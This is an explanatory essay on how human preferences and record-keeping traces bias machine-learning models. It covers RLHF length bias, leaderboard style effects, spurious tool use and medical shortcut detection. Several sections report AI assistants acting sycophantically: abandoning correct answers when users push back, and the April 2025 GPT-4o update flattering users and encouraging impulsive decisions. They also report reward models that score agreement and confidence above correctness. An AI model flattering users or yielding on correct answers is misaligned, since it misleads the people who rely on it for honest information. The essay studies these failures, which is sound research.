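1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. It gives each answer a score, R, and preferred answers should score higher.
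3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model can move from its earlier version.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to paired comparisons:

P(rater chooses answer 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer 1 is 50%. If answer 1 scores one point more, the chance is 73%. As in ordinary training, anything that predicts the rater's choice can raise an answer's score.

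Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so a well-fitted reward model scores the longer answer ln(1.5) = 0.41 points higher. The third step can greatly exaggerate this slight preference. By a standard result used in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), the best possible outcome of that step multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 1.5^(1/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. The odds are multiplied by about 25,000 at λ = 0.04, a value from one of the experiments below, and by 29 if the penalty is tripled. Real training stops short of this optimum, but raters' slight preference for length can still produce a model that nearly always writes long answers.

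### Length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from longer answers. They trained models with 7 billion parameters, small by today's standards, on three sets of preferences, only one of which came from hired raters. They measured length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Average length before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length |
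|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: human raters | 55.7% | 100 and 230 | 2% |
| Stack: votes on technical forums | 59.6% | 203 and 257 | 53% |
| RLCD: software | 63.1% | 59 and 94 | 27% |

For the last column, the researchers compared the rewards of answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, almost none of the improvement in reward remained. More of it remained on Stack, partly because the answers there were already near the maximum length, so the model could gain little by writing more.

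They then replaced the reward model with a formula that gave points only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained with the ordinary reward model. The results on the other two datasets were just as close. However, the judges were AI models that imitated human raters, and they may have favoured longer answers themselves. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model did not help on WebGPT, so training for length must also have changed the answers in other ways.

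The reward models' scores depended on length more than the raters' choices did. In the WebGPT data, raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the correlation between length and reward was 0.72. Most of the choices were hard for the reward model to predict, and in most of those it learned confidently, the raters had chosen the longer answer. This resembles the simplicity bias of image networks.

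Singhal and colleagues also balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the resulting model wrote shorter answers, and the judges preferred them to the ordinary RLHF model's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing, which suggests that it had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation with length barely changed.

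### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, LLaMA 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

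To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer the raters chose. The regression was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

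Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers optimised answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They concluded only that raters' preferences are probably part of the cause of sycophancy.

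### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The company began the release on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

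The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The other changes included how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the account does not establish how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The trial had the same weakness as a random test set, because one of its measures was the thumbs ratings that OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and let testers' doubts block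 a launch even when users' ratings are good.

### Are the raters to blame?

Two studies from late 2026 question how much sycophancy comes from raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user is often correct. They used an AI grader to score three sets of human preference data on how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

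| Preferences | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowd workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena: visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The researchers call raters' preference for answers that agree with the user weak, and it was often strongest when the user was right. The exceptions depended on who was rating: when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena but a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment.

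A weak preference can still matter. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two sets. This is almost the same as the 60% in the invented example about length, where the third step of RLHF could greatly magnify the raters' preference.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

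This is good evidence that sycophancy can develop without preference training, but raters may still have contributed. Developers often take the example answers for fine-tuning from existing models, which earlier raters may have influenced. The three models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion adjustable numbers, and their developers used methods that train directly on the preferred answers instead of fitting a separate reward model. The results may not apply to a product like ChatGPT, which OpenAI trains with several reward signals.

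Some agreement also arises after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

### Newer reward models and attempts to fix them

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now correct for it too strongly. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, each with an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer and a padded version of the correct one. The oldest reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones penalised them, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

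All five reward models also tended to score confident answers higher. When the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the models' accuracy at choosing them fell by an average of 22.6%. To test for sycophancy, the researchers used only questions that a reward model got right unaided, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models then scored the wrong answer above the correct one 24% to 63% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found a similar pattern in public reward models, which scored agreeing with the user above correcting them for a significant share of prompts containing a misconception.

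Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models' preferences with people's. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, and on more than half of the pairs testing jargon or vagueness. In the data used to train these models, when only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer had been preferred just 54.4% of the time, so the reward models had apparently learned a strong preference from a slight imbalance.

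To try to correct this, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, added it to the losing answer, and trained the reward models on these new pairs. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. But disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. The feature appeared only in the losing answers of the new pairs, so a model could learn to penalise it instead of ignoring it.

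*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses this problem by pairing two answers with an unrelated question and labeling them equally good. A reward model that favors bullet points regardless of content will get these pairs wrong.

Fein and colleagues edited the reward models without retraining them. They found a direction in a model's internal numbers that distinguished, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it. This reduced the biases towards length and confidence with little loss of general accuracy. It did not work for sycophancy, because making a model less likely to agree with wrong suggestions also made it less likely to agree with right ones.

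Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty for every token it wrote. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered open-ended factual questions less accurately. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty had caused the shift. Anyone who measured only length would have judged the penalty a success. The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out a similar side effect.

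### Votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank chatbots by the same kind of comparison. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes to give each chatbot a score.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the site's operators began to adjust for style. They added terms for differences in length and formatting:

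P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), β is a chatbot's score, each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the weight of that difference. Length had a weight of 0.249, while headers, lists and bold text each had a weight of 0.031 or less. Adjusting for style moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

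*RSI Arena* (2026) reports that the adjusted ranking has been the site's default since May 2025. The paper also applied the same method to two new sets of votes and got estimates for length of 0.17 and 0.39, with wide ranges that include the 2024 figure.

Developers can also tailor a model to the voters. In April 2025, The Decoder reported that an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell from second place to fifth after the adjustment. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to optimise for human preference.

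Adjusting for style does not necessarily make a ranking more accurate. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. Answers with more bold text won more often, even after the researchers accounted for which model wrote them, their length, other formatting and vocabulary. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. But for the 38 models that also appeared in a broad capability index, the leaderboard's correlation with that index fell from 0.72 to 0.64 after the adjustment.

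Bold text may sway voters, or better models may also lay out their answers better, and votes alone can't separate the two explanations. *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges that some users may not read both answers carefully. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues constructed pairs of answers that were meant to have the same content, and their results suggest that people do like lists. Reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and seldom disagreed with the human majority.

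### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can replace raters with a program that compares a maths answer with the correct one or runs a piece of code to see whether it works. Such a check doesn't reward flattery, but it doesn't necessarily remove flattery that a model has already learned. Two of the three open models in *Don't Blame The Preferences* were trained in a final stage with automatically checked rewards. Their sycophancy scores rose in five of six comparisons, by less than 2 points in three of them but by 12 in one. There was little reason to expect the scores to fall, because a reward for correct maths doesn't penalise a model for agreeing with a user about politics.

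When a program can't check the answers to a question, developers may have an AI judge grade them by written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a small model under judges told to emphasise or suppress a value. Emphasising the chosen values modestly increased inappropriate agreement, by about 3 points, while values picked at random had effects in both directions. No human rater compared these answers, but someone still has to decide which values the judge should reward.

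Even a reward for correct final answers can teach a model to act for the wrong reason. In *Spurious Tool Use* (September 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent, a language model that could search the web or run Python code, on 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 maths problems, where code helps. They added an irrelevant cue to every factual question and rewarded the agent only for correct final answers. Then they gave it new maths problems with and without the cue. The table shows how often it searched the web.

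| Cue | Harder maths, with and without cue | School maths, with and without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Label resembling a web index entry | 22.6% and 2.7% | 40.1% and 0.9% |
| Instruction to mark the final answer | 23.4% and 1.7% | 9.5% and 0.0% |
| The word "reference" in brackets | 9.5% and 1.8% | 21.3% and 1.2% |

The agent had learned to search when it saw the cue, but its final answers did not always reveal this. It solved only slightly fewer of the school maths problems with the web index label (83.0%) than without it (84.4%), because it could ignore a useless search and still get the right answer.

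When the researchers instead added cues suggesting Python to the maths problems, the cues had little effect on how often the agent ran code for factual questions. The agent had improved at factual questions during training but not at maths, and the researchers suggest that it links a cue only to a tool it has learned to use well. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only two tasks. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since the Python cues caused few extra searches even when added to factual questions.

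Deducting points for each unnecessary tool call almost eliminated the extra searches without lowering accuracy. But this fix again relied on a judgement about the agent's behaviour, because an AI judge used the researchers' definition to decide which calls were unnecessary.

The experiment concerns human decisions only indirectly, because nobody rated the agent's answers and the researchers planted the cues on purpose. The closest real equivalent would be a training set in which one team writes the search questions and another the maths problems, each with its own template. The templates would then reflect how people had divided the work. They might cause trouble only if they matched the tools quite consistently. In a test with the final-answer instruction, the effect was clear when 80% of the examples with the cue were search questions, but it vanished at 70%. The researchers ran each condition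 only once, on a model with 7 billion parameters and for 30 training steps, so that threshold could be quite different in a larger system.

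## When is it right for a model to use a human trace?

The agent that searched the web whenever it saw an irrelevant cue gained nothing from the cue. A doctor's order is different because the doctor had a reason for it. Researchers disagree about whether medical models should use such traces.

### The case for using them

Suppose a model predicts heart disease in general-practice patients, many of whom have no cholesterol reading. As Groenwold (2020) explains in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, a missing reading is probably a good sign, because no doctor saw a need for the test. Filling in a typical reading would discard that information.

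Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, call this informative presence. When the timing or frequency of measurements is informative, they call it informative observation. The simplest way to use a gap is to give the model a missing-value marker, R, which is 1 if the reading was missing and 0 if it was not:

log-odds of disease = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + γR

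Here x is the cholesterol reading or the value filled in for it, z is a variable recorded for everyone, such as age, and γ is how much a missing reading changes the prediction. Of the 36 papers on methods that Sisk and colleagues reviewed, 24 used markers like this one or simple summaries, such as the number of tests. More elaborate methods treat the patient's condition as a hidden state and estimate it partly from how often staff take measurements.

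Researchers estimating how much cholesterol contributes to heart disease usually regard these patterns as a nuisance, because they can bias the estimate. Sisk and colleagues argue that someone who only wants accurate predictions should see the patterns as an opportunity. Agniel and colleagues also conclude that hospital routines can reveal a patient's health if researchers model them explicitly, but they warn that records are unsuitable for many research questions when researchers ignore the context.

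Groenwold's simulation shows that knowing which values are missing can help a model predict risk. He generated 20,000 artificial patients whose risk depended on two factors. One was a measurement taken for about half of them, and the other was never recorded, like something a doctor notices but doesn't write down. Patients were more likely to have the measurement if either factor was high. A model with a marker for missing values reached an AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.663 for a model that had the measurement for every patient. The marker more than made up for the missing readings because it carried information about the unrecorded factor.

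### The case against

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a cycle in which a patient's condition affects what the doctor believes, the belief leads to an action, and the action changes the patient's condition. A model trained on these actions has information about the condition only through the doctor's beliefs. It may therefore predict what a typical doctor would do for a typical patient of this kind, in which case the doctor who ordered the test learns nothing new.

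These models can also break when doctors' habits change. Groenwold applied his model to another 20,000 artificial patients, varying who had the measurement:

| Patients with the measurement | AUROC | Average error in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| About half, under the original habits | 0.699 | 0.4 points too low |
| Everyone | 0.663 | 10.4 points too high |
| A random half | 0.541 | 2.4 points too low |
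| Nobody | 0.500 | 15.1 points too low |

When every patient had the measurement, the model overestimated risk because it had learned that only patients who worry their doctors get tested. When a random half had it, some of the drop in AUROC was unavoidable, since half the readings were missing and their absence was no longer informative. But by a rough calculation, a model suited to the new testing pattern would still have reached an AUROC of about 0.60. The simulation can't show how large such losses are in real hospitals.

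Installing the model may itself change the habits. If doctors have to fill in a score chart that includes cholesterol, they will probably measure it more often. High scores can also prompt extra tests, as in the troponin example. Groenwold suggests that habits may stay more stable if the record system calculates the risk in the background and doctors don't know which inputs it uses. But hiding the inputs would make it harder for doctors to notice that a score only reflects their own suspicions.

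### One model, two users

In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana argues that whether a model is correct depends on how people will use it. The pneumonia model, in which asthma lowers the predicted risk of death, is a good model for a health insurer that wants to know how many patients will die under current care. Somebody has to repair it before doctors use it to choose a patient's treatment. Similarly, Caruana would correct the model's risk curve for ages above 100 for doctors but leave it alone for an insurer.

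The insurer can safely use the model only to forecast. If the insurer stopped paying for asthmatics' intensive care because their predicted risk was low, it would make the same mistake as a hospital that sent them home.

Caruana's view is the most convincing of the three, and the other two are closer to it than they first appear. Sisk and colleagues warn that a link between testing and illness may not hold in another hospital. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend using models of doctors' actions to plan staffing and resources. The three disagree mostly about models that advise on individual patients.

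### Do models work better elsewhere if they use only causes?

Developers might avoid the dispute by using only features that cause the outcome. If smoking causes heart disease in one town, it should also do so in the next, whatever the local doctors' habits are. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this idea in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*

They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models in some settings and tested them in another. For example, they predicted income in New England with models trained on the rest of the United States, and deaths in hospital among Medicare patients with models trained on patients who had other insurance. They compared three sets of features:

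- Causal features, which almost certainly influence the outcome and are unlikely to result from it. For diabetes, these included education and having smoked in the past.
- Arguably causal features, which added those with a less certain or two-way link, such as obesity.
- All the available features, including consequences of the outcome. High blood pressure, for instance, can result from diabetes.

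The main comparison covered about 42,000 models. Models with all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both the original and new settings. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy in the new setting than models with only the causal features. Methods for finding stable causal patterns did no better than ordinary training on the arguably causal features.

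The strictly causal models used very few features, though. To predict deaths in hospital, they used 5 of 7,491. In seven of the tasks, they often did little more than predict the more common answer every time. The arguably causal models are a fairer comparison, and they did nearly as well as the models that used all the features. In *When Shifts Happen*, conference slides about these results, one widely used method was tested in new settings and scored 69.9% with strictly causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all of them. Most of the improvement over the strictly causal features therefore came from adding plausible causes that the strict definition had ruled out.

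Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examined the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal models and models with all the features. Many non-causal features had almost the same relationship to the outcome in the new setting as in the old ones, so a model had no reason to avoid them. Some of the supposedly causal features, such as race and place of birth in the income task, had changed more. Machlanski and colleagues then simulated an outcome y that depended on a causal feature x and several non-causal features r:

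y = ax + s(b · r) + random noise

The numbers a and b are fixed, and s sets the direction and strength of the non-causal link. In training, s was 1. The model with all the features did better when s was also 1 in testing, but the model with only x did better when s was −1.

The same formula shows how much a trace's link to the outcome has to weaken before a model would do better without the trace. Suppose x and r are independent and average zero. Ignoring r then adds an error proportional to s², and using r as the model learned to in training adds an error proportional to (1 − s)². In this simple case, using r is better as long as s is above 0.5, meaning the link has kept more than half its strength.

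*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for why the extra features helped. Settings often differ in confounders that nobody recorded, and non-causal features can partly stand in for them, as the marker for missing values did in Groenwold's simulation.

Nastl and Hardt's results support using every available feature to forecast outcomes for a new group under similar practices. Their new settings were mostly different groups of people, such as those in another region, school or insurance scheme. No hospital changed its treatment rules between training and testing, and nobody acted on the predictions. The results therefore don't show that a model will stay accurate after a change in policy, or what would happen to asthmatics if a hospital sent them home.

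Nastl and Hardt acknowledge this limit and name pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a case where causal models may still be necessary. Their other example is a set of models trained on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested on later years. When the hospital changed its record system in 2008, models that used the raw entries became much less accurate, but models stayed surprisingly accurate if researchers had first grouped entries that measured the same thing. Grouping entries is different from selecting causes, so this example only weakly supports causal models, but it does show that new software can make a model much less accurate even if the patients and their diseases stay the same.

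### Four questions to ask about a trace

A developer who is deciding whether to use a trace can ask:

- Is it in the record before the decision that the model should inform? If not, the model's test score is misleading, whatever its purpose.
- Does the person who gets the prediction already know it? An order can be informative to a manager and useless to the doctor who placed it.
- Will people keep leaving the trace in the same way once the model is in use?
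- Is the model supposed to forecast what will happen or guide what somebody does? A forecast can include the effects of current care, but a guide to treatment has to separate them from the patient's underlying risk.

The answers depend on how a hospital uses the model, as two examples show.

### Planning beds

Suppose a hospital uses a model every afternoon to predict how many of its 100 patients will leave the next day. Doctors have ordered take-home medicines for 20 of them. Usually, 90% of patients with such orders leave the next day, compared with 10% of the others. The model predicts that 18 of the 20 patients with orders and 8 of the other 80 will leave, freeing 26 beds.

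The order is a trace of a doctor's decision, but there is little reason not to use it. It is already in the record that afternoon, unlike the final diagnosis codes that inflated some published results. The doctors know about their own orders, but the bed manager can't read 100 charts. The manager needs only the total, so errors about individual patients partly cancel out. If patients leave independently of one another, the true number will usually be within about six of 26.

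The trace might not stay stable. If the pharmacy asked doctors to order take-home medicines for everyone on admission, the model would predict 90 free beds, though only about 26 patients would leave. The manager would at least discover the mistake by counting beds the next day.

The hospital would need to be more careful if it used the predictions to press doctors to discharge particular patients. The model would then be guiding care, and its forecasts could come true because staff acted on them. The predictions would only show who usually leaves, so the hospital could not rely on them to decide who can leave safely.

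### An early-warning alarm

An alarm that tells staff a patient is getting worse has to work before they notice and act. Before treatment began, the original Epic sepsis model did no better than guessing. But an alarm that relies on human traces can still be useful if it passes one person's knowledge to someone else.

Nurses often record worries about a patient in chart comments. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (2021) reports that colleagues rarely view these comments. The CONCERN Early Warning System estimates a patient's risk from patterns in how nurses monitor patients and chart their care. Sarah Rossetti, first author of a trial of the system, said in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that it works by "making nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team".

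These traces seem to add information that vital signs lack. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026) trained models to predict cardiac arrest or death 12 hours ahead. The F-measure, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of events that the model catches, was 0.16 with clinical data such as vital signs, 0.19 with signs of nurses' concern and 0.25 with both. All three scores are low, so even the best model would miss many events or raise many false alarms.

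Columbia DBMI's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* reports a randomised trial in which hospital units using CONCERN had a 35.6% lower risk of death, 11.2% shorter stays and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis than units giving usual care. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%, perhaps because doctors responded sooner. The fall in deaths is very large and needs confirmation in another trial, although random assignment makes it more credible than the similar fall in the before-and-after study of Epic's scores.

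The trial shows that an alarm can rely on human traces and still help patients. It does not show that the nurses' traces caused the benefit, because an alarm that used only vital signs might also have beaten usual care. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (2026) notes that the benefit of monitoring may depend on how staff communicate and respond to a warning, as well as on how accurately a model detects trouble.

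Nurses may also chart differently once they know that their comments can set off an alarm. The alarm was live during the trial, so the results reflect any such changes in that period, but not later ones. For example, if a hospital began to require an hourly comment on every patient, the comments would no longer show which patients the nurses were worried about.

What staff do with a low score also matters. An alarm that only prompts extra checks can waste time, but it doesn't reduce anyone's care. If staff checked low-scoring patients less often, they could repeat the asthma mistake, since some of those patients may be doing well only because nurses watch them closely.

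Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also suggest comparing doctors' actions with what a model predicts from the medical evidence. Suppose a patient has a CT scan for a possible blood clot in the lung. One model predicts a high risk from the scan, while another predicts a low risk from what the doctor did afterwards. Either the first model is wrong about the scan or the doctor has missed something, so somebody should look at the scan again.

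## How can such a shortcut be found?

Before developers can decide whether a model should use a trace, they have to know that it does. They need to show both that the trace predicts the label in the data and that the model relies on it, two findings that people often confuse. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from MultiNLI, one of the collections of sentence pairs that crowd workers wrote. The odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high if it contains "never" as if it does not. This pattern comes from the workers' habits and would exist even if nobody had trained a model on their sentences. A model trained on them may use the word, or it may have learned a better way to recognize contradictions.

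### Is the trace in the data?

The simplest test is to train a model on only the suspected trace. If the model does better than guessing, the trace predicts the label. Hypothesis-only tests of language datasets used this method, as did the fracture predictions based on the scanner and the department but no X-ray.

Researchers can also compare the trace directly between the two classes. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) did this for voice anti-spoofing, the task of telling real voices from machine-generated ones. They used data from ASVspoof, a series of public competitions. Such data reflect people's choices about which speech generators to include, how to process the recordings and whether to trim the silence around the words. In the 2019 recordings, the amount of silence differed strongly between real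 and fake voices. For several speech generators, the length of the silence at the start would have been enough to identify the fakes.

Neither method shows that a particular model uses the trace. The trace might appear in a hospital's files but not in the images the model receives, in which case the model could not use it.

G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, checks for that too. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe how it gives two scores to each recorded attribute of a dataset, such as the patient's age or the year of the picture. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label:

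utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Take the clinic whose staff write notes on 80% of diseased films and 10% of healthy ones, and suppose that half the films show the disease. The uncertainty about a film is 1 bit before anyone looks for a note and about 0.60 bits afterwards, so the note's utility is 0.40 bits. (G-AUDIT also adjusts for the number of categories.)

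Detectability is how well a model can predict the attribute from the images or text. If the staff wrote their notes on the envelope instead of the film, the utility would still be 0.40 bits, but the detectability would be zero. A network might also predict the notes by recognising the disease, so where the disease causes what the image shows, G-AUDIT trains separate predictors for diseased and healthy cases.

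Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign. These are four of the seven attributes they scored:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the picture | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The researchers had resized all the pictures to the same dimensions, yet a network could still predict each one's original height. Image height doesn't cause cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic a picture came from. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes how this can happen when a clinic with mostly high-risk patients and a general practice use different cameras.

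The utilities look small, so the researchers estimated how much they could hurt a model's performance. They added an obvious artificial mark to the pictures, made it about as informative as the real attributes, and then reversed its link to the label in the test set. The AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because real attributes are rarely so easy to detect and their correlations with the label rarely reverse completely.

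In medical notes labelled for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex for two of three tasks. In intensive-care records, a missing temperature reading was one of the most detectable attributes, as expected, since the data marked it with a special value.

G-AUDIT identifies possible shortcuts, but an attribute that causes the disease can also score high on both measures, so someone with medical knowledge has to sort the list. The tool can also score only recorded attributes. If no column records which pictures contain a ruler, the ruler will not be on the list, although a related attribute such as the clinic might be. There is some evidence that the scores predict problems. An earlier version for images, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably picked out nearly invisible artefacts in a check against hundreds of trained models.

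News reports have blurred the distinction between data and models. The headline in ICT&health refers to hidden bias in medical AI, but the tool examines datasets. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* also mentions a model that gave 40% more false positives on skin pictures with clinicians' markings, which an audit of the dataset could not have shown.

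### Does the model rely on it?

One way to find a shortcut is to hide the task signal and check whether the model stays accurate. If the clinic blacks out the lungs on every test film, a model that uses only the notes keeps its AUROC of 0.85, while one that uses only the lungs falls to 0.5. The surgical model in *SurgCheck* failed this kind of test, losing only 5 to 7 points without the picture.

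Researchers have to run this test on the finished model. If they retrain it on the blacked-out films, a good score shows only that the notes are in the data, because the new model had nothing else to learn from. Covering part of an image can also give misleading results, because the edge of the black patch may reveal the shape of the lungs, or the model may fail because its training films had no patches.

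When records are timestamped, researchers can instead delete everything from the moment somebody acted. Doing this lowered the original Epic sepsis model's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.47, though probably in part because the model had less data. The deletion also leaves in everything from before the first recorded action. If a worried nurse had been checking the patient more often before any doctor ordered a test, the extra readings would remain.

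Neither of these tests helps much if the developer doesn't know which trace to suspect. In that case, testing the model at a site with different practices may reveal a problem that nobody has identified. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* recommends testing a model on an independent dataset to detect a bias, then changing the training data or the model to confirm or reject each possible cause.

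The second step is necessary because a model can do worse elsewhere without having learned a shortcut. For example, recordings sent over a bad telephone line are harder for any detector. Rubio and colleagues suggest comparing models, because ordinary distribution shift should hurt all of them about equally, whereas the loss of a trace should hurt only those that relied on it. In their tests, telephone compression raised the error scores of two differently trained networks by similar amounts, 81% and 68%. But compression could raise some models' error scores to about five times their starting value, so the comparison is only a rough guide. A shortcut that works at both sites, such as the chest drain, may not reduce performance at all.

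Matching cases on how people handled them can expose a shared shortcut, provided that somebody recorded the relevant details. Matching reduced the hip-fracture model's performance to chance. *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test to a network that decides whether two recordings are of the same person. It used VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrities' voices from YouTube, and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. This was 0.11% when the same-speaker pairs came from the same recording, with the same room and microphone, and 0.69% when they came from different recordings. It rose to 2.63% when the different-speaker pairs also shared a gender and a country.

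Those increases don't all come from shortcuts. People of the same gender and country often sound more alike, and one person's voice varies from day to day, so matching also makes it harder to recognize speakers by voice alone. Whoever drew up the standard VoxCeleb test lists still included some same-recording pairs, which makes the task look easier than it is.

### Changing one feature and nothing else

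The most direct evidence comes from changing only the suspected trace in a case. If the model's answer also changes, the trace must have influenced it.

Sahidullah and colleagues showed how completely a trace can determine a voice detector's answers. They altered some of the 2019 ASVspoof recordings, for instance by compressing them as MP3 files, and retrained two detectors, an older statistical model and a newer neural network. The table shows equal error rates, where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% means that every answer is wrong.

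| Recordings altered | Older model, MP3 | Neural network, MP3 | Neural network, added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.2% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| Only the fakes, in training and testing | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| The fakes in training, the real voices in testing | 97.9% | 36.0% | 100.0% |

When the trace marked the fakes in both training and testing, both detectors seemed almost perfect. When the researchers moved it to the real voices for the test, the older model got nearly everything wrong, and so did the neural network when the trace was noise. Changing the loudness had much less effect.

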